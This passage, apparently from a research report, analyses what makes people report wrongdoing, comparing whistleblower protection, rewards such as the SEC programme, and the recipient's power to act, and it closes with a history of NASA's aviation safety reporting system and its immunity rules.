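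Protection took two forms. With guaranteed pay, the manager could not take anything from an employee who had filed a complaint. With anonymity, the manager learned of the complaint only after deciding how to treat the employee.

| | Reported embezzlement | Reported falsely | Managers who embezzled | Managers who trusted the employee with points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 72% | 13% | 41% | 30% |
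| Guaranteed pay | 87% | 31% | 24% | 26% |
| Anonymity | 84% | 22% | 32% | 34% |
| Both | 89% | 54% | 8% | 17% |

False reports rose in this experiment too, but embezzlement fell sharply, possibly because of how the recipient handled reports. Managers could be sure that a complaint would lead to an investigation, while employers in the earlier experiment faced prosecutors who had begun to ignore reports. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

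Trust fell when employees had both kinds of protection. The researchers' explanation is that a manager who embezzles and gets away with it learns that the employee is loyal, and managers were more trusting after embezzlement that nobody had reported. If so, some of the lost cooperation was between managers who embezzled and employees who kept quiet about it, and losing it might not hurt a company. The fall is also uncertain, because only 19 managers took part in the anonymous sessions and everyone played the rounds with guaranteed pay last, after some employees had already disappointed their managers.

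Investigating every report creates a different problem, because the employer can infer from an investigation that somebody has reported. Mechtenberg and colleagues describe a theoretical paper by Chassang and Padró i Miquel which concludes that decisions to investigate should not depend too closely on reports. Suppose a regulator receives complaints about 10 of 100 similar workplaces and inspects only those 10. Each manager who gets a visit then knows that someone complained. If the regulator also inspects 10 of the other workplaces at random, a manager who gets a visit can be only 50% sure that someone complained. The extra inspections protect reporters without any change in the law, but the regulator has to pay for them.

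### Paying for reports

Only a few countries offer rewards. In a 2016 OECD survey that Mechtenberg and colleagues cite, 30% of 27 countries had some incentive for whistleblowers, counting fast handling and follow-up as well as money. The United States has the oldest and largest programmes. Its False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of what the government recovers.

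*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) compared healthcare, where companies do a lot of business with the government and this law often applies, with other industries. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. Across all 216 frauds in the study, which took place at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, employees uncovered 17%, more than the SEC, the auditors or the media did.

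Rewards may not account for all of this large difference. Healthcare staff often have professional codes that require them to speak up, and fraudulent bills leave a paper trail that many employees can see. The law also lets employees who already know about a fraud expose it by suing, which would raise their share even if the money attracted nobody. Healthcare frauds also made up only a small part of the sample.

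The SEC's programme, which the Dodd-Frank Act created in 2010, pays whistleblowers without requiring them to sue. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person qualifies by volunteering original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The award is between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. When the largest possible award is no more than $5 million, the whistleblower normally gets the full 30%.

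The National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) gives the recent figures. The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Total awards | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 348 |

Tips rose by half between 2023 and 2025 while award money fell by 90%. If people responded closely to the amount on offer, tips should have fallen too. The tip count is a poor measure, however, because two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Without them, the count still rose sharply, from just under 10,000 in 2024 to about 15,000 in 2025, a year when awards fell by three-quarters. Potential reporters may remember the famous awards and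 not follow the annual totals. Tips may also have become easier to write. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblower lawyers credit artificial intelligence with a surge of tips, some of which may turn into "compelling" cases.

Few of these people will get any money. The SEC made awards to 48 people in 2025 and 65 in 2026. Most awards are for tips from earlier years, but on any reasonable count well under 1% of tips earn one. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, calls the agency's recent approach "more stingy", though still supportive of the programme. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, has been more generous lately, paying out more than $150 million in two months, according to Corso (2026) in *CFTC Touts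 'Record' Year With $150M To Whistleblowers*.

Enforcement may matter more to reporters than awards, because the SEC pays only when it wins a case and collects the money. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower gave substantial help and qualified for an award but received nothing because the SEC had collected nothing. The SEC received about 23 tips for every enforcement action in 2023 and about 75 in 2026. The agency says it is deliberately bringing fewer and more serious cases, and many cases don't start with a tip. Still, a tip is now probably less likely to lead to enforcement.

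In the earlier example of a person who would lose a whole career, *c* is 500 and *i × s* is 0.3. The costs of reporting come to 153, so a fix worth 100 could never justify them. With a reward worth 250 that the reporter gets only if the recipient succeeds, the left side becomes 0.5 × 350 = 175 when *p* is 0.5, and the person reports. When *p* is 0.1, it is only 35, and the person does not report. This kind of reward can therefore make up for a great deal of danger, but not if the recipient seldom acts.

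Paying only for proven cases should discourage lies, much as the laboratory law did by protecting only confirmed reporters. It does less to discourage tips with little chance of success, since sending one takes almost no effort. The SEC can ban people who make three or more frivolous award claims, and it banned five people in 2025.

A percentage reward also means that an employee can earn more by letting a fraud grow. The SEC therefore cuts awards for unreasonable delay (eight times in 2025) and for taking part in the misconduct (four times). It may also raise the award of someone who used the company's internal channel first. Percentage schemes pay nothing for a report that leads to no fine, which rules out most near misses and any danger that no law forbids.

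### Money and moral motives

Many people dislike the idea of paying for reports because they think money will drive out the sense of duty that leads most whistleblowers to act, an effect economists call crowding out. A payment might make people see reporting as a job they can decline, or make them worry that others will see them as informers.

Laboratory studies have mostly found that rewards increase reporting. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) found that money made participants more willing to report, and saw no sign that it substantially weakened their other motives. Schmolke and Utikal found that rewards, fines for keeping quiet and simple commands to report all raised reporting.

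A field experiment by Fiorin (2023) found the opposite. Employees in an education system became less willing to report their colleagues' absences when they would receive money for it and the colleague would face consequences. This is plausible because most people would be embarrassed to profit from getting a colleague into trouble, and would have to keep working with them. Students in a laboratory do not have this problem. Someone who reports a company's chief executive to the SEC for fraud may respond to rewards more like the students than the teachers, since the culprit is usually more powerful than the reporter and the victims are outsiders. No experiment has tested this directly with real careers at stake.

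A reward reduces reporting overall only if it puts off more people than it attracts. Suppose that 40 of 100 witnesses would report out of duty, and that a reward persuades 15 of the other 60. Total reports would fall only if the reward put off more than 15 of the 40, or about 38% of them. That could happen in a staff room, where few people want the money and many find the offer insulting. It seems much less likely for serious corporate fraud, where witnesses who object to the money can report without claiming it.

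## Studies that compare the recipient with protection

Most of the experiments on anonymity, legal protection and rewards varied one feature and kept the recipient the same. They can show that a feature matters, but not whether it matters more than the recipient does. To compare the recipient with protection, researchers have to ask the same people whether they think the recipient would act and whether reporting would be safe.

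Few researchers have studied both the recipient's power and protection for whistleblowers, and fewer have measured them separately. An employee who says that the company would support a whistleblower may expect it to investigate the report, to stop a manager from retaliating, or both.

### Three surveys of employees' beliefs

Anvari recruited employees online for three surveys. In two of them (301 and 304 people), participants imagined members of their own workgroup doing something wrong, described it briefly, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they would report it. The third survey covered 300 people who had seen real wrongdoing in their workgroup during the past year. They picked the most serious case they had wanted to stop, and 55% said they had reported it.

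Anvari added questions about the recipient's power only after the first survey, so the comparison rests on the other two, one about imagined cases and one about real ones. Three of the beliefs they cover matter here:

- the agency's power: whether the body that receives reports has the authority, power and resources to deal with them
- institutional support: whether the organisation encourages reporting, would back the reporter and protects people from retaliation
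- personal costs: whether the workgroup would retaliate or think badly of the reporter

In Anvari's theory, each belief leads people to report by making them feel able to change the group through the agency. This is the feeling of vicarious power in the 2019 model. The analysis therefore estimates an "indirect effect" for each belief, the part of its link with reporting that passes through this feeling. In imagined cases, each extra point for the agency's power went with 0.27 more points for the feeling, and each extra point for the feeling went with 0.67 more points of willingness to report. The indirect effect is the product of the two, 0.18.

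The table also gives the standard deviation of the answers, the effect multiplied by that standard deviation, and the plain correlation between each belief and reporting. Anvari scored costs in reverse, so a positive figure means people who expected lower costs were more likely to report.

| | Indirect effect per point | Spread | Effect × spread | Correlation with reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
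| **Imagined cases** | | | | |
| Agency's power | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Institutional support | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Low personal costs | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| **Real cases** | | | | |
| Agency's power | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Institutional support | 0.49 | 1.01 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Low personal costs | 0.28 | 1.12 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Simply ranking the indirect effects would be misleading, because each gives the effect of one point on a scale, and a point is a bigger step on some scales than on others. In imagined cases, people differed much less about the agency's power than about costs. Adjusting for this narrows the gap between the two effects, from 0.18 for the agency's power and 0.10 for costs to 0.13 and 0.11.

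The two surveys also measured different outcomes. One measured willingness to report on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other measured whether people had reported a real case, so its effects are in log-odds, a unit for yes-or-no outcomes. The similarity between the 0.18 and 0.19 for the agency's power is therefore a coincidence. For someone with the average 55% chance of having reported, an increase of one standard deviation in the agency's power would raise that chance to about 59%, compared with 62% for low costs and 66% for support.

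Institutional support ranks first on every measure. Of the other two factors, the agency's power has the stronger correlation in the survey of imagined cases, and low costs do in the survey of real cases. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so either difference could be due to chance.

The indirect effects also leave out any influence that does not pass through the feeling of power. A rough calculation from Anvari's figures that includes this influence makes costs look less important. In imagined cases, an extra point for support goes with 0.41 more willingness to report, compared with 0.17 for the agency's power and 0.07 for low costs. In real cases, an extra point for support goes with an 11 percentage point higher chance of having reported, compared with 4 for low costs and 2 for the agency's power. Among people who expect the same support, views on the agency's power and on costs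 make little difference to whether they report in real cases.

### What "support" measures

The support scale measures more than protection, so an effect of support does not show that protection matters more than the recipient. Two of its four statements are about protection from retaliation, one is about encouragement to report, and one is about support in general, which could mean acting on the report. As evidence that support has a causal effect, Anvari cites an experiment by Seifert and colleagues that varied whether the organisation had acted effectively on earlier reports. That experiment tested the recipient's willingness to act, so it supports the conclusion that the recipient matters more.

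The measure of felt power has the same problem. Three of its eight statements concern whether a report would work, three concern whether it would be safe, and two concern whether reporting is possible or reasonable. An indirect effect through the combined score therefore cannot show which belief produced it. Anvari acknowledges that one score may be too simple, since someone can expect a report to be effective and still have bad consequences for them. A version with separate scores for effectiveness and personal consequences also fits the data. The data are public, so another researcher could repeat the analysis with separate scores.

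Few participants thought their agency was weak. On average, they rated its power 4.4 out of 5 in imagined cases and 4.0 in real ones. This leaves little evidence about what people do when the recipient cannot act, which is when its power should matter most. The agency's power may have had little effect only because most participants assumed the agency could act.

The agency was also inside the participant's own organisation. The same senior managers may decide how much authority it has and how well it protects people who report, which could explain why participants who rated its power highly also tended to expect support (correlations of 0.53 and 0.42). The surveys therefore compare features of an internal channel and are not evidence of how much a regulator's power matters.

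Oelrich's survey in China, Germany and Russia allows another comparison in real cases, because its score for a company's compliance measures partly reflects whether the company acts on wrongdoing. Besides a compliance officer, a code of conduct and training, the score counts whether the employee thought that a colleague caught taking a bribe would probably get a formal warning or a review with management. Based on standard deviations for the whole sample, employees whose compliance score was one standard deviation higher were about 19 percentage points more likely to have reported, while those whose fear was one standard deviation higher were about 10 points less likely.

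Both scores include other factors. One counts training and a code of conduct, which have more to do with knowledge than with the recipient's will, and the fear score also covers doubts about the recipient. On balance, Oelrich's figures somewhat support the view that the recipient matters more than protection, but they would fit equally well if well-run companies did everything better.

### Beliefs that change after a report

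In Anvari's survey of real cases and in Oelrich's, participants described their beliefs after they had reported or kept quiet. This may explain a puzzling result in a large statistical summary of the research. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, and separated studies of intentions from studies of actual reports. Bjørkelo and Bye, in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, discuss several of the results:

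| Factor | Link with intentions | Link with actual reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of retaliation | Negative | None |
| Climate that favours whistleblowing | Positive | Positive |
| Seniority of the job | Positive | Positive |
| Job satisfaction | −0.01 | 0.19 |

At first sight, the threat of retaliation affects people's stated willingness to report but not whether they report. If that were right, money spent on protection would be largely wasted.

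Bjørkelo and Bye think the conclusion is premature, and they use one of the studies in the summary to explain why. Miceli and Near (1984) analysed how confident US federal employees were that they would escape retaliation if they reported something, and whether they had seen wrongdoing in the past year and reported it. People who had reported outside their organisation saw the highest risk, followed by silent witnesses, people who had reported only internally, and people who had seen nothing. The external whistleblowers may well have learned about the risk by reporting, in which case their answers are weak evidence of what they expected beforehand.

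Surveying people only after they have reported could hide a real effect of fear. Suppose silent witnesses rate the risk of retaliation at 4 out of 5, while people who are about to report rate it at 3, so fear is keeping some witnesses quiet. After the reports, half of the reporters suffer retaliation and raise their rating to 5, and the other half stay at 3. The reporters now average 4, the same as the silent witnesses. A researcher who surveys everyone at this point would find no link between fear and reporting.

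Disappointment with the recipient can hide the importance of recipient power in the same way, and probably did to some extent among Australian public servants. The bias can therefore make either side of the comparison look weaker, depending on which belief changes more after a report. Job satisfaction may be distorted too. People who reported and stayed in their jobs were slightly more satisfied than witnesses who stayed silent, but this could be because their reports went well.

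Studies of intentions avoid this problem, but intentions may not predict acts. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found only two studies that measured both, and the average correlation between them was 0.05. In one of the two, employees of a fast-food restaurant said whether they would report a colleague who stole french fries and whether they had reported such a theft in the past year. The correlation was 0.18. This is a poor test because the intention was measured after the act, and someone who had suffered for an earlier report might have decided never to make another. In another study, bank employees with personal experience of whistleblowing were somewhat less willing to report a hypothetical case.

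Anvari recommends surveying the same people before and after they see wrongdoing, which would avoid both problems. Bjørkelo and Bye knew of no published field study that had done this.

### Reasons for silence

Another approach is to ask witnesses why they kept quiet. Near and colleagues (2004), in *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?*, analysed a survey of employees at a large military base. The main reason witnesses gave for not reporting was that they thought nothing could be done to put things right. Anvari cites the same study as evidence that the risks of reporting also keep people quiet.

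Australian public servants gave a similar answer. More of the witnesses who stayed silent mentioned futility than fear of reprisal. But "nothing could be done" and "nothing would be done" may be different complaints. An employee who thinks nothing could be done may believe that no available recipient has the authority or evidence to stop the wrongdoing. One who thinks nothing would be done may believe that managers have the authority but don't want to use it. A regulator with new powers would address the first complaint, but perhaps not the second.

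Near and colleagues also found that witnesses of mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified breaches of the law were significantly more likely to report than witnesses of theft, waste, safety problems or discrimination. Most incident-reporting schemes are for safety problems, which were among the types less likely to be reported. The type of wrongdoing was also related to people's reasons for silence, the quality of their evidence and how comprehensive the retaliation was. The balance between the recipient and protection may therefore differ between a safety problem and a case of harassment, and a survey that pools the two gives an average that depends on the mix of cases witnesses saw.

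As in the Australian survey, people may give reasons that make them look good. *When do people whistle-blow?* (Fradera, 2012) summarises a study by Miceli, Near and two colleagues that instead looked for factors that distinguished people who reported from people who did not. The study used 3,288 questionnaires from a military base, possibly the same one, so the two studies may not be independent.

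Witnesses were more likely to report if they had strong evidence and leverage in the situation. A finance expert, for example, has leverage over budget irregularities but not age discrimination. According to Bjørkelo and Bye, leverage multiplied the odds of reporting by 2.34, compared with 1.43 for a proactive personality. Leverage is the witness's own influence, not the recipient's power, but it probably works partly by making the recipient more likely to listen.

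Witnesses were less likely to report if their co-workers were afraid to, or thought that someone else would. This measure combines fear with the belief that reporting is another person's job. Miceli and her colleagues suggested that organisations often focus on protecting people after they report, and could give more attention to the period before, for example by teaching staff how much evidence is enough.

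### A tally of 217 studies

Nicholls and colleagues cast the widest net. The 217 studies in their review had 289,458 participants between them, though half of the studies had fewer than 225. In 117 studies, participants responded to a hypothetical case. Another 70 collected general views about whistleblowing, and only 30 dealt with past events. Some of the review's counts bear on the recipient and others on protection:

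| People were more willing to report if they ... | Studies |
|---|---|
| trusted their organisation and its managers | 16 |
| expected lower personal costs | 15 |
| worked for an organisation with policies that protect whistleblowers | 5 |
| knew that the organisation had dealt well with an earlier report | 3 |
| thought the organisation handled reports effectively | 1 |
| expected the organisation to act on a report | 1 |

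The figure of five for protective policies should be four, because it includes the experiment in which promises of protection made auditors less willing to report.

The table has about 20 results that favour protection and five that favour the recipient, but these counts don't show which matters more. The number of studies depends on what researchers chose to examine, and the downsides of reporting are a standard question in scenario studies. Counting also gives a study of five people the same weight as a study of 42,020 and doesn't measure the size of an effect. Trust, the most common entry, fits either explanation, since people may trust a manager to investigate or to keep them safe.

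The review covers only peer-reviewed articles in English, so it may leave out studies that found no effect. For this comparison, it shows most clearly that researchers have studied the dangers of reporting much more than whether people think reporting will work.

### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases, dating from 1978 to 2020, at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded what seemed to encourage the person and what seemed to hold them back.

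| Discouraging factor | Present | Absent | Unclear | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social pressure | 14 | 7 | 9 | 47–77% |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 | 40–83% |

The ranges are wide because the factor is counted as absent in all the unclear cases for the lower figure and as present in all of them for the upper figure. Without the unclear cases, fear was about as common (13 of 18, 72%) as doubt about the recipient (12 of 17, 71%).

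This does not mean that the two deter people equally, because everybody in the sample reported. Beri and Baker call this "selecting for the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome to be explained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people witness wrongdoing and 100 report it. Of the 900 who fear retaliation, 70 report (8%), and of the 100 who do not, 30 report (30%). Of the 700 who doubt the recipient, 70 report (10%), and of the 300 who do not, 30 report (10%). Fear then cuts reporting by almost three-quarters and doubt has no effect, yet 70% of the people who report are afraid and 70% have doubts. If the figures for fear and doubt were swapped, those two percentages would stay the same, but only doubt would deter people. Telling the two cases apart would require data on people who did not report.

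Beri and Baker tried to reduce the problem by noting, where they could, what colleagues who had kept quiet were facing. They used this information to judge the whistleblowers' motives but thought it too sparse and imprecise to publish.

The sample is also biased because, according to Beri and Baker, it includes only people whose reports had some effect, so all of them eventually found a recipient who could help. A nurse who told two managers without result and then gave up would not be on a list of notable whistleblowers. Ordinary witnesses therefore probably doubt recipients more often than these 30 did, and with better reason. The most frightened witnesses are missing too, so it is hard to know whether the sample understates the importance of the recipient or of protection more.

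Fame affects the other findings, and probably partly explains why only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity when they reported. Two of those four lost it. Protection or anonymity seems to have been part of the motivation in eight cases. Beri and Baker also suspect that distress affected whistleblowers' judgement, so some who failed to protect themselves may not have decided that they could do without protection.

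Half of the first reports in the sample went outside the organisation, compared with at least 83% of the final ones. The whistleblowers may have been looking for a recipient with more power, particularly as going outside did not keep them safe. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and reporting harmed the careers of about half. But cases that went outside are more likely to become famous and so to be in the sample, which makes the calls to the British advice line better evidence for the shift to outside recipients.

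### Whether the features add up

If a government can afford both a stronger regulator and better protection, it matters whether their effects are independent. Suppose 20% of witnesses report when they have a weak recipient and no protection, 35% report with only a stronger recipient, and 30% report with only protection. If the effects add up, 45% should report with both. If protection has more effect when the recipient might act, 60% might report. If each can substitute for the other, only 38% might.

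Several writers favour the idea that protection needs a good recipient to be effective. Cahyaningtyas and Apandi (2026), in *Determinants of Individual Tendencies in Whistleblowing*, reviewed 75 articles about the public sector and concluded that legal protection and moral values are necessary, but not enough without supportive leaders, psychological safety and credible reporting systems. This is plausible, but they sorted the articles by theme and did not test whether the effect of protection changes with the recipient. They also did not show that protection is necessary, and many people in the surveys above reported without much of it. Nicholls and colleagues recommend combining protection, support and rewards for whistleblowers, but say that nobody has yet tested whether a combination works better.

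The two experiments in which an anonymous or outside hotline helped most after a company had handled an earlier report badly seem to suggest instead that protection can make up for a weak recipient. However, a badly handled report shows people that reporting is dangerous as well as that the recipient is weak. An outside hotline also changes both the danger and the recipient, because it hides the reporter's voice from colleagues and puts someone else in charge of the first response. The results may show only that people want protection more when they can see that they need it.

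Anvari's surveys can't show whether the effects of support, the agency's power and low costs add up. Each had its own indirect effect in both surveys, but the calculation assumes that an extra point for one belief has the same effect whatever the other beliefs are. The answers also make this hard to test. In imagined cases, a neutral 3 out of 5 for the agency's power was already nearly two standard deviations below average, so very few people combined good protection with a recipient they thought useless.

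The most reasonable guess is that the effects of a capable recipient and of protection roughly add up for people who have some confidence in the recipient and face a moderate risk, but not at the extremes. In the illustrative model, protection makes no difference to someone who expects the report to achieve nothing, and neither does a capable recipient to someone who expects to lose everything. The evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it. Higher unemployment benefits increased complaints to a regulator that could inspect workplaces and impose penalties. Many witnesses who stayed silent say they thought reporting would be futile, which greater safety alone would not change.

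Protection can also change how the recipient acts. In the Hamburg laboratory, prosecutors investigated fewer reports once the law protected everyone who made one, so the benefit of protection depended on how the recipient coped with weak claims. Beri and Baker similarly argue that rewards achieve little if an understaffed office fails to act on true reports. They recommend properly funding the office that sorts tips, as well as protecting and paying the people who send them. In both cases, the features affect each other through the number and quality of reports the recipient gets, an effect that surveys of individual beliefs cannot detect.

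A direct test would need four groups of witnesses, with a strong or a weak recipient and with or without protection. If about half of witnesses report, detecting a 10-point effect of one feature takes roughly 800 witnesses at the usual statistical standards. Detecting a 10-point difference in the effect of protection between strong and weak recipients takes about 3,100. Anvari's 300 real cases are far too few for either. Only about one employee in five has suspected a serious economic crime at work, so a survey of fraud would have to reach about 16,000 employees to find 3,100 witnesses, and more if organisations differ from one another. The recent Australian and New Zealand project was about that size. An experiment in which 3,100 people each read one of four versions of the same case would be much cheaper, but it would measure only what people say they would do.

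## Safety reporting in aviation and other industries

Most of the witnesses in those studies were deciding whether to report somebody else. A pilot who descends too early or a nurse who gives the wrong dose can report the incident only by admitting their own mistake, and may be the only person who knows how it happened. The recipient most able to fix the problem can also be the one they fear most. A regulator that can rewrite a confusing landing procedure can usually also suspend the pilot's licence, so its power raises the chance of punishment (*s*) and the cost of that punishment (*c*) as well as the chance of a fix (*p*).

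### From the regulator to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and flew into a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

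The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces US flying rules, opened a reporting scheme in spring 1975. Bill Reynard, a lawyer who later directed the scheme that replaced it, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the FAA's scheme offered limited immunity from the start. The FAA promised not to discipline people who promptly reported an incident, or anyone else involved, unless there had been a crime, an accident, recklessness, deliberate misconduct or gross negligence. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) says the scheme had received no reports after six months.

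Pilots had reason to doubt the promise of immunity. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA scheme that collected reports of near collisions between 1968 and 1971. The FAA revoked immunity for people who reported after about a year. Reports then fell so far that the scheme produced no useful results, and the FAA abandoned it. Many in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had given it. The Air Line Pilots Association told the FAA that it could not receive the reports in a new system.

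The FAA therefore asked NASA to run the system. NASA does research on aviation as well as space, and it has no authority to discipline pilots. Organisations representing pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft owners also agreed to recommend the system to their members after the FAA removed the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft from the planned database.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, 1976). Eisenbraun puts the increase over the FAA's scheme at about tenfold, which suggests that the FAA did receive a few reports. By 1979, ASRS was receiving more than 5,000 a year, though its designers had expected 2,000.

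### The life of one report

Eisenbraun and Reynard describe how ASRS handled a report in its first two decades:

1. A pilot writes an account of the incident on a form, gives contact details on a detachable strip, and posts the form to NASA.
2. A lawyer or pilot on the staff reads it. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. These are the only reports that leave NASA with a name attached, and they earn no immunity.
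3. An analyst who specialises in, say, air traffic control studies the report and phones the pilot if anything is unclear. In 1979, about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters.
4. The analyst removes the strip and anything else that could identify the pilot, the airline or the aircraft. NASA aimed to do this within 72 hours.
5. NASA posts the strip back with a date stamp, as the pilot's proof of having reported. A thank-you letter, blank forms and the latest issue of a safety newsletter go with it.
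6. Analysts record what contributed to the incident and what kept it from becoming an accident, and add the report to a database. In the early years, NASA destroyed the original 45 days after entering it.

Once NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter, it no longer knows who wrote the report and so cannot reveal the name. Eisenbraun found no breach of confidentiality in the first 17,000 reports. More than 99% of reports now arrive electronically, but analysts still remove the names.

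Because reports are confidential, analysts may not contact other people to check a pilot's account. ASRS can therefore learn how pilots explain their mistakes but cannot establish exactly what happened. Its reports are also a poor measure of how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many pilots had the same experience and did not report it.

If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to someone who can deal with it. On a dark night, air traffic controllers let a pilot approaching Las Vegas descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot was worried about the terrain and asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. ASRS had already received a similar report, so NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. The FAA employed the controllers, so in this case the regulator was also the organisation at fault.

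NASA could not order changes, but in the reporting system's first quarter it sent 130 alerts and received 108 replies, and recipients were acting on 70 of the alerts. An organisation without the power to punish could therefore still prompt action. However, a single report is now less likely to lead to an alert. NASA sent about one alert for every 11 reports in that first quarter, and has sent about one for every 280 over the system's lifetime. Reports can still be useful without an alert, since researchers search the database for patterns, but pilots who file a report today can't expect it to lead to a visible fix.

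### What immunity adds

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of immunity. *Use immunity* means the authorities will not use the report as evidence against the reporter. *Transactional immunity* means they will not punish the conduct the report describes, even if they learn of it from somebody else. ASRS offered both. Originally, a report sent within five days of an incident protected everyone involved. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported the incident, and dropped the case if somebody had.

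Transactional immunity gives people a reason to report that has nothing to do with safety. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 10% chance that the FAA will discover a violation anyway, and a suspension would do 50 units of harm. If filing a report with NASA prevents the suspension, it spares the pilot an expected 5 units of harm. If filing takes 3 units of effort, the pilot should do it, even believing that nobody will read the report. The pilot then reports to NASA because the FAA has the power to punish.

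In 1979, Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed ending transactional immunity but keeping confidentiality. He said that at least one airline was giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and Bond blamed immunity for preventing another 116. John Burton, the congressman who chaired the committee overseeing the FAA, replied that about 28% of the lost cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA in time. In another 40%, the FAA's equipment or procedures were at fault. ASRS managers checked about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found that only 175 matched a report.

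The two sides compromised. From July 1979, immunity covered only the person who filed the report, and only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA had not previously found that person in violation. The FAA later changed the second condition to no violation in the previous five years. When immunity applied, the FAA could investigate and record a violation, but it could not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. A new regulation also banned it from using the reports as evidence.

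Reports kept rising after immunity was narrowed, so the change did not ruin the system. By 1997, ASRS was receiving about 32,000 a year (*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 1997). The increase doesn't rule out harm, though, because a colleague's report no longer protected the rest of the crew, which gave each member a reason to send one. Eisenbraun predicted that this could keep the number of reports up while changing their character.

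Controllers may have reacted differently. Their union's president had warned that they would be reluctant to report if their reports could implicate colleagues. Before the change, controllers sent 44.5% of more than 14,000 reports, or roughly 2,000 controller reports a year. In March 1996, they sent 83 of 2,568, according to NASA's *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996), a rate of about 1,000 a year. One month is weak evidence. The government had also sacked most of the country's controllers after a strike in 1981, so the decline may have had little to do with immunity.

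Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity. ASRS has always offered some of both, so its history can't be used to test this. The collapse of the near-collision scheme supports the view that some immunity is necessary, but in that case the regulator had broken a promise, which probably did more damage than never making one would have.

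### What the change of recipient shows

It is tempting to credit the success of ASRS to the change of recipient, but several other things changed at the same time.

| | FAA scheme, 1975 | NASA system, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from discipline | Yes, limited | Yes, limited |
| Who knew the reporter's name | The FAA | NASA, until it removed the name |
| Aviation organisations | Mostly opposed | Recommended it to members |
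| Reports | None or few | 1,464 in the first quarter |

Immunity alone was clearly not enough, since the FAA's scheme already offered it, but the terms may have improved. Linda Connell, another former director of ASRS, says that an FAA official insisted on making the incentives "really strong". The new confidentiality cannot be separated from the change of recipient, because the FAA could not have kept names secret from itself. The organisations might in principle have given their support without the move, but the pilots' union had made the move a condition. The comparison therefore shows that a recipient without power to punish, together with the guarantees this made possible, did far better than a regulator pilots distrusted. It doesn't show how a regulator with a good reputation would have done.

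Later growth in reporting to ASRS is weaker evidence of NASA's appeal than it seems, because airlines forward most of the reports. ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates up to 126,000 reports a year, of which airlines forward 107,100 from their own reporting programmes. About 18,900 come directly from the people who wrote them, fewer than the total ASRS received in 1997.

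Most reports now start with the reporter's employer, which can also punish the reporter. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes one kind of airline programme, in which pilots report mistakes to their company and the FAA grants them limited immunity. Labour unions help to run these programmes. This suggests that people will report their own errors to a powerful recipient if they trust its promise of protection, and a union that can object when the company breaks that promise gives them good reason to trust it. Convenience probably matters too, because the pilot fills in one form and the airline passes it on.

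NASA's reputation has not been enough to get most railroads to join its confidential reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting in nine US industries to draw lessons for AI. It reports that only 23 of 800 railroad companies joined the system, which NASA runs on the aviation model, and that some later left because they thought it ineffective. The system receives about 4,000 reports a year. Staff can use it only if their employer has signed an agreement, so those at other companies cannot report through it even if they trust NASA.

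### Hospitals

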